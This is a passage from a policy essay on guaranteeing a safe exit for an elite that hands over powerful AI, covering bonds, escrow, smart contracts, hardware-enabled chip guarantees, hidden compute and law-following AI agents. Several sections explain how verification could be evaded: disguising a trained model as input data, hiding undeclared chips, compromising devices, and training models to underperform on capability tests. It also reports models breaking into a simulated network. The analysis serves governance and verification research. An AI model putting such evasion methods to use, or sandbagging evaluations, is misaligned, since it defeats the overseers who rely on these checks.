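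In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) applied the idea to business. A supplier builds equipment that is useful only for one buyer's orders, and the buyer posts a bond in case it cancels. In Williamson's simple model, the ideal hostage is a sum of money equal to the supplier's investment, which discourages careless cancellation and fully compensates the supplier. But a supplier that keeps the bond after a cancellation may try to cause one, for instance by withholding information while obeying the letter of the contract. It may also have invested less than it claims. And since no contract foresees everything, the two sides may still haggle.

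This is why Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to hand over the ugly one as a hostage, since the captors will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) uses the same story to distinguish a hostage from collateral. Collateral is usually worth about as much to the holder as to the giver, while a hostage is worth little to anyone but the giver.

The negotiators of an exit would have to choose carefully who receives a forfeited bond. Paying it to the elite would compensate the victims of a breach, but some members might then gain from provoking one. If fifty people were under protection, for example, the arrest of one junior executive could make the other forty-nine richer.

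If the custodian keeps the bond when the successor breaks its promise, the successor can bargain with the custodian. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can threaten to accept $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and then offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a successor that expects to gain 40 from a prosecution could offer the custodian 10 to cancel a bond of 100. The custodian gets nothing if the successor keeps its promise, so it gains by accepting.

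Destroying the money would remove both temptations, but after a breach, destroying it helps nobody, so everyone has a reason to call it off. Schelling proposes making the bet with many people, so that buying them all off is too much trouble, or using an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

### Three designs

An escrow could serve an exit guarantee in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each involves money in a foreign account.

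| | Successor's bond | Retirement fund | Elite's bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To deter prosecution or expropriation | To keep the elite's wealth out of the successor's reach | To deter the elite from trying to return |
| Who pays | The successor's taxpayers, or foreign donors on their behalf | The elite, from wealth it already has, or a foreign donor | The elite |
| Who holds the assets | A bank or government outside the country | A foreign trustee | A custodian that neither side controls |
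| What triggers release | The successor gets the bond back when the guarantee ends, and loses it if a protected person goes to prison or loses protected property | The trustee pays the elite on fixed dates | The elite gets the bond back in instalments, and loses the rest if it tries to retake power |
| Who judges the trigger | Arbitrators whom neither side can replace | The trustee, who mostly has to check the date and that the beneficiary is alive | Arbitrators, helped by inspectors who can search for hidden AI systems |

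How well a successor's bond works depends largely on how the negotiators define a breach. A bond that the successor lost only for repealing an amnesty would not have helped Chile's officers, because the wording of their amnesty never changed. Schelling advises tying a bargain to something both sides can observe, even if it isn't quite what they care about. For example, the successor might lose the bond if anyone on a list of names spends more than thirty days in custody. But it could then lose the bond because of decisions by judges it doesn't control, which would give it a reason to pressure them.

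A successor's bond may also deter less than its size suggests, because politicians who gain votes by breaking the guarantee forfeit taxpayers' money rather than their own. If a president cares only a quarter as much about treasury losses as about equal political gains, a bond of 100 has the deterrent effect of one worth 25.

A retirement fund instead reduces G by leaving the successor less to seize. The Globalist's *Golden Handcuffs* (2017) mentions an externally funded version, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's $5 million prize for African leaders who hand over power peacefully after losing an election or reaching their term limit. The prize usually goes unclaimed. That sum would be negligible to the owners of a leading AI company, so their fund would have to come mostly from their own wealth.

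A successor who cannot seize a fund held abroad could still arrest its beneficiary, a former executive, and demand a signature that transfers the money. The beneficiary is safer if the trustee pays only a modest monthly income and ignores any instruction to pay more. Schelling makes a similar point about the secret ballot, which makes it hard for voters to sell their votes but also protects them from coercion.

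An elite's bond would have to be very large unless the handover had already weakened the elite. In the worked example from Fearon and Francois's model, staying in power was worth 6.55 to the elite. If it kept half its strength after leaving, an attempt to return would be worth about 3.28. With a 0.8 chance of forfeiture, deterring the attempt would take a bond of about 4.1, roughly two fifths of the value of the state's entire income for ever. If the elite kept only a twentieth of its strength, 0.41 would be enough. (Both figures leave out any pension that the elite would also lose.)

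If the elite forfeits its bond, the money shouldn't go to the successor government, which would then profit from falsely accusing the elite of a plot. Negotiators who save money by using one account as both the elite's retirement fund and its bond create the same danger. The former rulers' income would then depend on a disputed judgment about their conduct, whereas a separate retirement fund could pay out on fixed dates with little else to verify.

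### Which costs make a promise believable

The fullest analysis of escrow for powerful AI, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), concerns states. It examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who aren't reassured might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that lead. The paper compares four kinds of cost that a government can take on to support a promise.

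| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does the cost depend on whether it keeps the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets in escrow |

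Rivals can't use sunk or instalment costs to tell whether a government is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive government would pay any amount that a restrained one would. Suppose that an aggressive government would gain 50 from crushing its rivals, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. If the rivals demand a sunk cost of 60 as proof of good intentions, the aggressive government can pay it, wait, and later take its 50. Its net loss of 10 is better than losing 20 in a war, so it would refuse only a demand above 70. A restrained government would refuse any demand above 20, because it has no later gain to offset the payment.

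This counts against a proposal in the Globalist article, which argues that the United States should have guaranteed the safety of Raoul Cédras, the leader of Haiti's junta in the 1990s, if he forfeited assets and spent a period under house arrest. The forfeiture might have satisfied people who wanted to see him punished. But he would have lost the assets however he behaved afterwards, so losing them would have given him no reason to stay out of politics.

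A penalty that applies only after a breach can deter one. If the government in the example loses its escrow only by attacking, a restrained government loses nothing, however large the escrow, and an aggressive one also holds back once the escrow is worth at least 50. The rivals still don't know which kind of government they face, but they don't need to, because neither kind would then attack. Patell and Guest find that such a penalty reveals a government's type only in a special case, where the aggressive government is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused.

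In an exit, the successor government is in the position of the United States, since it is about to receive the AI systems and has to promise restraint. The elite is in the position of the rivals, and its refusal to leave corresponds to preventive war. The result about costs depends only on who moves when and what each side gains, so it should carry over. But a foreign rival keeps its own army and courts while it waits to see whether the promise holds. A retired elite lives under the successor's police, unless it goes abroad, and has little chance to respond to a breach, so it needs more protection in place before it leaves.

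Patell and Guest show that evidence of a government's good intentions can fail to reassure a rival if the government may later turn aggressive. The rival holds back only if the chance of this is no greater than the cost of war divided by what the rival would lose in an attack. For the president in the earlier example, staying in office was worth 2 less than a safe retirement and prison was worth 7 less, so the president would leave only if the chance of a hostile successor was at most 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Over several decades of elections, the chance is probably higher. If a successor's bond is large enough to deter even the most hostile likely government, the president needn't guess who will win.

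### When the gain outgrows the bond

Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow: when to return the assets, how much to hold, and how to stop the stronger party from stealing them.

A fixed return date gives an aggressive government a reason to wait until it has its money back before acting. Patell and Guest suggest that setting the date some years after AI reaches an agreed level could at least give rivals time to catch up. This would do little for a former elite, whose members can't expect to become stronger and need protection for the rest of their lives. The successor's bond would probably have to stay in escrow until the last of them died.

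The amount to hold in escrow is harder to settle, because fast economic growth could make any fixed sum trivial. Suppose a successor posts a bond of 100 and has a 0.8 chance of losing it if it breaks its promise, for an expected loss of 80. It would at first gain 40 by seizing the elite's protected property, but that gain grows by 30 per cent a year.

| Years after the exit | Gain from breaking the promise | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
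|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| 1 | 52 | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 67.6 | 80 | Yes |
| 3 | 87.9 | 80 | No |

The promise fails during the third year, even though the bond started at twice the necessary size. Doubling the bond to 200 would add only 2.6 years. The first government would have to post about 131,000 for the promise to last thirty years.

Investing the bond helps only if the bond grows about as fast as the gain. At a return of 5 per cent, the promise fails in the fourth year instead of the third. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow as the economy grows, but the successor would have to make those payments, and skipping one would add to what it saves by breaking the promise. After two years, when the gain is 67.6, a demand for more than 12.4 would already make a breach worthwhile. So the payments would need to start early, while the bond is still comfortably larger than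 the gain. Patell and Guest also suggest using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A government might well hate to lose its national treasures, and if the custodian couldn't sell them, they would also be close to Parisi's idea of a hostage.

A bond would keep pace with the value of the protected property more easily if it consisted of the same kind of asset. If the elite keeps shares in AI companies and the successor also posts shares in those companies, a boom raises the value of both the property and the bond. But the companies are probably in the successor's own country, where it could cancel the custodian's shares by law, so the fastest-growing assets may also be the easiest for the successor to take back.

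Patell and Guest still worry that a government with powerful AI could steal its assets back. They suggest that the custodian destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack on a rival, so that the aggressor would have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time. When a successor breaks an exit guarantee, the custodian may have only an arrest to notice, not an attack, and the successor could quietly empty the account before the arrest. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

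Land and registered shares are harder to steal than digital money. A thief who copies the secret key to digital money can spend it, but ownership of land or registered shares depends on courts, banks and other owners recognising the claim, and they can refuse to recognise a change that a hacker made. A custodian worried about AI-enabled theft would do well to prefer such assets and to keep records of them in several countries.

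### Chips abroad

Patell and Guest's most original proposal is to let the owner keep using the assets in escrow. The United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run AI systems. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the owner doesn't need the assets back to use them, the escrow can last indefinitely.

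To back an exit guarantee, the successor could keep part of the country's compute with a foreign host. The two sides should probably agree on a share of the total, say a fifth, because a fixed set of chips would lose value as newer ones came out. If the chips in the example lost 30 per cent of their value each year and nobody replaced them, the promise would fail in the second year. A one-fifth share, with chips replaced regularly, would grow with the country's AI industry and so perhaps with the gain from breaking the promise.

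The host, however, could use seized chips itself. In Parisi's terms they would be collateral, and the host might look for an excuse to declare a breach. If the chips needed a digital key that only the successor held, the host could still destroy them or switch them off but would gain little by keeping them. The successor would also have to trust the host not to cut off its access to the chips during an unrelated dispute.

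Chips are a poor asset for funding the elite's retirement. Former rulers could live well on the rent from a foreign data centre, but they could also use it to secretly run a copy of the AI systems they had handed over. The successor could accept such an arrangement only if it could check what the chips were doing, for example through verification built into the hardware.

### Iran's money and Russia's reserves

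Iran's experience suggests that who can block the release of money matters more than who holds it. In September 2023, as part of a deal in which the United States and Iran also exchanged prisoners, the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where Iran was to spend it on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine. The following month, after Hamas attacked Israel, US officials said that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. By then Iran had already released its prisoners, so it had nothing left to withhold in response.

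Iran's frozen assets in Qatar were still in dispute in the summer of 2026. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war in the region, with 60 days set aside for talks on a final agreement (Prokerala, *Iran's President says 6-billion-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released*, 2026). On 29 June President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Qatar would release $6 billion of the $12 billion in Iranian assets there (The New Indian Express, *Iran's president says USD 6 billion in frozen assets in Qatar*, 2026). But US officials said that Iran had not yet received any of its frozen assets (Subash, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*, 2026).

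Qatar held the accounts, but the United States, itself a party to the bargain, in effect decided whether Iran could use them, because a bank that defies American sanctions risks losing access to dollars. An elite with a retirement fund abroad would face the same danger if its successor, or a close ally of its successor, could put similar pressure on the trustee.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments blocked its central bank's access to roughly $300 billion in reserves. The bank had kept this money abroad as ordinary reserves and had never agreed to an escrow. About €210 billion of it was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. In 2024 the EU began sending Ukraine most of the profits that Euroclear earned on the money.

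At first, the EU had to renew its freeze on Russia's assets every six months by unanimous vote, so a single government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended. A week later its leaders failed to agree on using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine, and decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion instead. Belgium had objected that it might have to repay Russia if a court later ruled against the scheme.

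Russia, a nuclear power, spent years trying to recover its money from Belgium, a much smaller country, and failed. This is encouraging for escrow in that a custodian doesn't need to be stronger than the party whose assets it holds. Belgium's caution also fits Schelling's point about reputation, since Euroclear's business depends on clients trusting that their assets are safe.

But the freeze didn't prevent the invasion. Western governments had threatened sanctions without making it clear that Russia would lose these reserves, and Russia left a great deal of money within their reach. A bond deters only if the party that might lose it believes, before acting, that the penalty will be enforced. The hope of getting the reserves back could still give Russia a reason to settle, but only if it believes Europe would return them.

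The changes in the rules should worry any elite that plans to rely on a foreign account after leaving power. A fund in Brussels might be safe from the successor but not from European voters, who could come to regard the former elite as criminals. Dividing the money among several custodians helps less than it seems to, because their decisions may not be independent. If each of four custodians had an independent 20 per cent chance of siding with the successor, the chance that all four did so would be only 0.16 per cent, but in 2022 the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others acted within days of one another.

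### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. It holds digital money and pays it out under conditions written in its code. No single bank or government can stop it, so it might seem to remove the need to trust a custodian.

The best-known test came in 2016 on Ethereum, the main network for such programs. Investors had put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a fund called the DAO, which ran on smart contracts. In June an attacker used a mistake in the code to move out about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, but the code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, now called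 Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

So the people who run a blockchain can override a contract that no single party could change. They did so to undo a theft, but they could use the same power against a hated former elite's pension. That power isn't easy to use, though. In 2017 another coding error locked up about 514,000 ether belonging to users of Parity, a digital wallet, and a proposal to release it failed the following year for lack of support. A successor that controlled much of the world's compute might find it easier than those users did to persuade a network.

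*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two further weaknesses. The operators who put transactions in order can see what others are about to do and profit by inserting their own transactions first. A contract can also run exactly as written on false information. This second weakness is serious for an exit guarantee because a program can't observe whether a former minister is in prison or whether a new tax amounts to expropriation. Someone has to report these things, and whoever does so in effect decides whether the guarantee has been broken.

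In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers whether an AI system could play a similar role. Several parties' AI systems would build an arbitrator together, so that none could secretly bias it, and it would check whether the parties really meant to keep their commitments. Leskelä expects that the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and doubts that the agreements it made possible would always justify building it. In an exit, the two sides would also have to build it before the handover, while the elite still had its own AI systems to check the work.

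## Sharing computing power with verified use

A former elite could keep AI chips instead of money. It could use them to write software or run a business, and sell the results without waiting for a government to pay. A tenth of the country's compute would also keep pace with economic growth better than a fixed pension. But the successor government would worry that the elite could use the same chips to return to power. The settlement therefore has to let the successor verify how the elite uses its chips, and stop the successor from taking them back.

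### Income, access and the off switch

An elite that bargains for "10 per cent of the compute" could end up with very different things:

| | What the holder gets | How a successor could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim on income | A tenth of the profits | Stop paying, or change the law |
| Right to run jobs | AI work that the holder directs | Cut the power or the network connection |
| Off switch | No income, but the ability to make others lose theirs | Disable the switch or replace the machines |

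A claim on income and a right to run jobs are worth something only while the people who run the data centre cooperate. An off switch works even if they object, but it can only destroy value.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, drew a similar distinction for ordinary citizens. They ranked ways of sharing wealth in an economy where AI has taken most jobs, from least to most control over the machines:

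- Under philanthropy, the owners of the machines choose to give some of the income away.
- Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens' only control is their vote for a government that can tax and regulate firms.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, which can vote on company policy and collect dividends wherever the firm moves.
- Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves.
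- In the extreme version, citizens also own physical equipment fitted with kill switches, which let them redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly as an extreme version of the idea, and warn of immense risks if they were badly designed. The argument for them is that switching off machines could replace the strike, which may have helped workers win democracy and the welfare state.

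Trammell and Ho also recognise that this may be too gloomy, because rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour they don't value highly. That is less reassuring for a former elite, since far fewer taxpayers expect to need support as deposed rulers than in old age.

The same switch could protect either side. In Fearon and Francois's model, staying in power is worth the full 10 to an elite that faces no risk of an uprising, and leaving would save nothing. If citizens could keep a fifth of the country's income switched off while the elite ruled, staying would be worth only 8. A handover that ended the shutdown would restore the other 2 for the sides to share. The elite might then leave, provided it kept at least 80 per cent of its strength afterwards and its threat to return had at least a 97 per cent chance of lasting each further year. But an elite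 this secure has no reason to allow the switches, so citizens would need to have them before it became secure.

After the handover, the elite could hold the switches instead. Suppose the elite's chips are worth 10 to the successor. If the successor seizes them, the elite has a 0.8 chance of being able to shut down other chips worth 20. The successor's expected loss of 16 exceeds its gain of 10, so the guarantee passes the test G ≤ q × F, but it does so because people who have supposedly given up power can still do the country a lot of damage.

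### How a hardware-enabled guarantee works

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a way to verify and limit what AI chips do, with agreements between states in mind. The hardware would work the same way for an exit agreement, but a retired elite, unlike a state, probably couldn't guard its own data centres.

The design starts with a sealed enclosure around an AI chip, or a group of chips, and a small second computer called a guarantee processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. These include the key it uses to sign statements, so nobody can use a device that has been tampered with to sign new ones. The parties can also choose to have the device permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

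The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It produces attestations, which are signed statements by the hardware about what it is running or has run. These can reveal very little. For example, three devices might record how many arithmetic operations each contributed to a model, and a combined attestation would show the other side only that the total was below an agreed limit, and nothing about how the model works.

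The processor can also hold a ruleset, a program that sets out what the chip may do. It accepts a ruleset only if the right people have signed it digitally. What happens on a violation depends on how the parties configure the device:

- If it only verifies, the owner can break the rules but can't then obtain an attestation of having kept them. The other side has to notice and respond.
- If it enforces, the processor blocks the forbidden job before it runs.

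An owner can also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, which means accepting a ruleset for a fixed period without being able to remove it early. Other parties can verify the commitment. If the owner has promised to renew it some months before it expires, a missed renewal gives the others warning while the old rules still apply.

A chip with a remote off switch requires a new signed licence periodically and stops working without one. The issuer switches the chip off by not renewing the licence. The design relies on licences because whoever has the chip could block a "stop" message.

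Limits on training are harder to enforce, because thousands of chips work on a model together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to count their combined operations. Each device keeps a list of every chip that could have influenced its data, with the number of operations that chip had performed. It sends this list with any data it passes on, and the receiving device keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip.

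Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip A would add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. Keeping a separate count for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000. A list of these counts for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

### A tenth of a cluster

Suppose the two sides divide a cluster of 100,000 chips. The former elite keeps 10,000 and may not use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train any one model. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

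| | Elite's 10,000 chips | Successor's 90,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a day | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 3 days |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | 289 days (forbidden) | 32 days |

The elite could match the successor's month-long training run in less than ten months if the cap didn't force it to stop after 29 days.

The obvious way to get around the cap is to train a model up to the limit, copy it off the devices, and bring it back disguised as data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should examine large inputs, or that the devices should accept only data that is already some months old. They estimate that with a three-month delay, exceeding the cap tenfold would take at least thirty months.

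A cruder limit, on how fast data can move between groups of chips, might work almost as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours this approach. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but an external link that can carry little more than text. The group could run a finished model, but the link would be too slow for the constant exchange of data needed to train one across many groups. The elite's 10,000 chips would form 78 such groups, and a single group would need about six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of the elite's code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slow connections, which weakens this limit.

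The elite may not need to train much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how one state could place a sealed copy of its leading model on another state's devices. The recipient could use the model privately but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the sender couldn't take the copy back. In an exit, the successor could receive the weights while the elite kept a sealed copy on its own chips. The elite could then use the AI systems productively but couldn't develop or spread them.

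### What each side can check

| Question | Who needs to know | What the hardware can show |
|---|---|---|
| Has the elite exceeded the training cap on its declared chips? | Successor | Yes, if the seals and the counting hold up |
| Are the chips where they should be? | Both | Usually only the country, from how quickly the chip exchanges messages with a trusted computer; more precisely if that computer is close by |
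| Has anyone changed the rules? | Both | Yes, the device can attest to its current version |
| Are 10,000 chips still a tenth of the total? | Elite | Only if the successor declares and verifies its own chips too |
| What does the elite do with the results? | Successor | No |
| Does anyone have other chips? | Both | No |
| Will the electricity stay on? | Elite | No |

Petrie and colleagues stress that a device can't detect the purpose of a computation. An AI system that searches software for weaknesses runs much the same computations whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them. Ten thousand chips could run a great many AI agents, so a cap on training would leave some of the return threat in place. The elite could also combine several models, each below the cap, into one larger system, though that system would probably be less capable than a single model of the same total size.

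A ruleset can stop a chip from working but can't keep it working after someone cuts the power. The hardware therefore enforces the elite's promise not to train large models much better than it enforces the successor's promise to leave the chips alone.

Aarne and Petrie consider letting rival blocs of states disable much of each other's compute through licences, mainly to give leverage to the side that is falling behind. Their work suggests a remedy for exits, in which some of the successor's chips might need a licence from the elite. To stop the elite from withholding licences in every quarrel, the sides could agree that licences lapse only if the elite's own chips are shut off. But nobody can tell from a chip that is off who turned it off. The elite could unplug its machines and blame the successor, much as Williamson's supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the bond. Someone would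 still have to judge who was at fault.

### Who holds the update keys

The rules have to be changeable because programmers make mistakes and AI methods change. But whoever holds the update keys can rewrite the guarantee, so a successor that held them alone could quickly cancel the elite's share without breaking any seals.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that several parties should hold keys and that a device should accept an update only when enough of them have signed it. If the elite, the successor and an outside party hold one key each and two signatures are enough, the successor and the outsider can abolish the elite's share, while the elite and the outsider can abolish the training cap. An update can also change whose signatures count, so any two holders could permanently shut out the third.

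Requiring all three signatures prevents this but lets any one party block a repair. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a flaw in the devices and then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. A former elite that had found a way around its training cap would have the same reason to refuse.

Expiry dates create another problem. To make owners install new rules, each version might last only three months, after which the device locks. A party could then threaten to let every chip in the country lock unless the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. But if one signature is enough, the elite could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones on some of its chips. If two are required, the successor and the outsider could refuse to sign and let the elite's chips lock.

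A partial answer is a baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A device whose licence or rules had expired would fall back to it and could still do certain work, such as running an approved model. This would be the most durable part of the bargain for the elite, but also the hardest to repair, because nobody could force them to install a correction.

A retired executive who holds a key and lives where the successor controls the police could come under pressure to sign, just as the beneficiary of a foreign fund could. Splitting the elite's key among several people in different countries would help, but they could fall out or die.

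### How close the parts are to working

For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They identified six largely independent ways to verify how someone uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

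Some parts already exist. Nvidia and other companies have built chips that let several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on an AI model. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee device that uses detailed power measurements. They also think a nation-state could probably defeat today's best tamper-proof enclosures.

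| Step | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building a working version outside the chip companies | $10 million to $100 million | Petrie and Aarne |
| Deploying it, if it fits existing chips easily | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Replacing older chips in leading AI work with ones that have it built in | 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts | Petrie and Aarne |
| Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

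Petrie and Aarne's estimates, published in April 2025, imply that a project started that month would have finished between 2027 and 2029 in the easier case. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of research.

An exit settlement might cost far less than a treaty. Replacing the elite's 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and replacing the whole cluster would cost $3 billion. The successor could also station inspectors in the building, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

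The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready for use, but they may work poorly in this case. They work because large AI projects involve many people who might talk. For example, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. A former elite whose AI agents did most of its engineering might need only a few trusted colleagues.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of this applies only to chips the successor knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing AI agreements into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

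Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres by how many H100 chips would do the same work. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the site fits in a 12-metre container. These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

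In the worked example, the elite's agreed share is 10,000 chips. The elite could secretly keep a second set of the same size, with no cap on training, and the successor might never find out.

Purchase records help somewhat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. A successor could also search buildings, demand electricity records and question suppliers at home, advantages that foreign inspectors lack. Chips the elite had hidden abroad would be much harder to find.

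Even declared chips could be compromised before they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with all 10,000 of the elite's chips, this sampling would almost certainly reveal it. If they had tampered with 100, the chance of catching one would be about 10 per cent. An illegal training run takes many chips, so sampling is a reasonable defence against it. But one compromised device might be enough to leak the sealed model, and sampling would have only a one in a thousand chance of catching that device.

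### A fixed share doesn't stay fixed

An Epoch AI analysis cited by Petrie and Aarne suggests that old chips lose their value for leading AI work within 2.7 to 3.9 years of the launch of a new generation. This helps the successor, because a secret hoard becomes less useful if the elite can't add to it. But the chips in the elite's legitimate share age too. If the country's total compute doubled every year and nobody replaced the elite's 10,000 chips, their share of the total would fall from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent in three years.

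A stock of chips protects the elite best at the start, so the settlement would have to oblige the successor to deliver new chips regularly. This adds a promise that the successor could later break.

Better training methods, by contrast, weaken the cap. Suppose researchers learn each year to get the same results with a third of the computation. Two years after the exit, the elite could use its 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model that would have taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the start, which is almost the 10<sup>26</sup> model the cap was meant to prevent.

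Progress could also speed up. Aarne and Petrie point out that AI systems already appear to help researchers find better methods, and that whoever has more compute can devote more of it to this work. The elite's cap wouldn't prevent that, because it limits the size of a training run, not the number of AI agents the elite uses for research.

The successor would benefit from better methods too, and might stay well ahead of the elite. That lead would be reassuring if the danger were a contest between the two sides' AI systems, but less so if a model that reached a certain ability could do serious harm no matter what systems the successor had.

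Lowering the cap over time would need the elite's signature if the update rules gave it a veto. The sides could instead limit what a model can do, as measured by tests. Aarne and Petrie consider this sounder in principle but difficult in practice, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to build defences.

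### Broken signatures and export rules

The scheme relies on cryptography throughout. Someone who could forge the parties' signatures could install new rules, and someone who could forge a device's signature could produce false attestations. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, whose development AI might speed up.

A guarantee that must last an elite's lifetime may outlive any one signature method, so the parties should plan to replace the method at least once. They would have to do so before anyone broke the old method, because after that a forger could also approve updates. Some of the code that checks signatures may be in permanent memory that updates can't change, in which case the parties would have to replace the chips.

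An elite that used its chips from abroad would also face a legal risk. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, and such controls could block replacement chips. One of the proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would also restrict non-member countries' access to cloud computing. If the elite's chips were in one country, its members in another and the chip supplier in a third, any of the three governments could cut off the elite's access even if the successor kept its promise.

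## AI systems that follow and enforce a settlement

An AI agent that handles the paperwork for an arrest might be able to tell whether the arrest breaks an exit guarantee. A chip can't do this, though it can prove how many operations it has run. If agents did most of a successor government's work, the two sides could train those agents to refuse any order that broke the guarantee.

AI could fill three separate roles in such a settlement:

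| Role | What the system does | How a successor could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Carries out the government's orders, except those that breach the guarantee | Use people, or agents without the restriction |
| Judge | Decides whether a breach has occurred | Put pressure on the judge, or supply false evidence |
| Enforcer | Imposes the penalty | Disable it before the breach |

A settlement could use AI for only one role. For example, AI agents that refuse to violate the settlement could work alongside a human court and a bond held in a foreign bank.

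### Agents that refuse an order

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Punishing officials after the fact often fails because they have immunity, the state pays their damages or a president pardons them (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). An agent that refuses to help before the law is broken avoids this problem. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before giving AI agents any power, governments verify that the agents will refuse illegal orders.

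Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, carried the idea over to agreements between states. A treaty-following AI is an agent that obeys its operator except where an order would breach a named agreement. The text of the agreement is its reference. Many agents already write out their reasoning before they act, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest adding a legal check at that point:

1. The agent looks for anything in the order, or in its own plan for carrying it out, that might conflict with the agreement.
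2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings.
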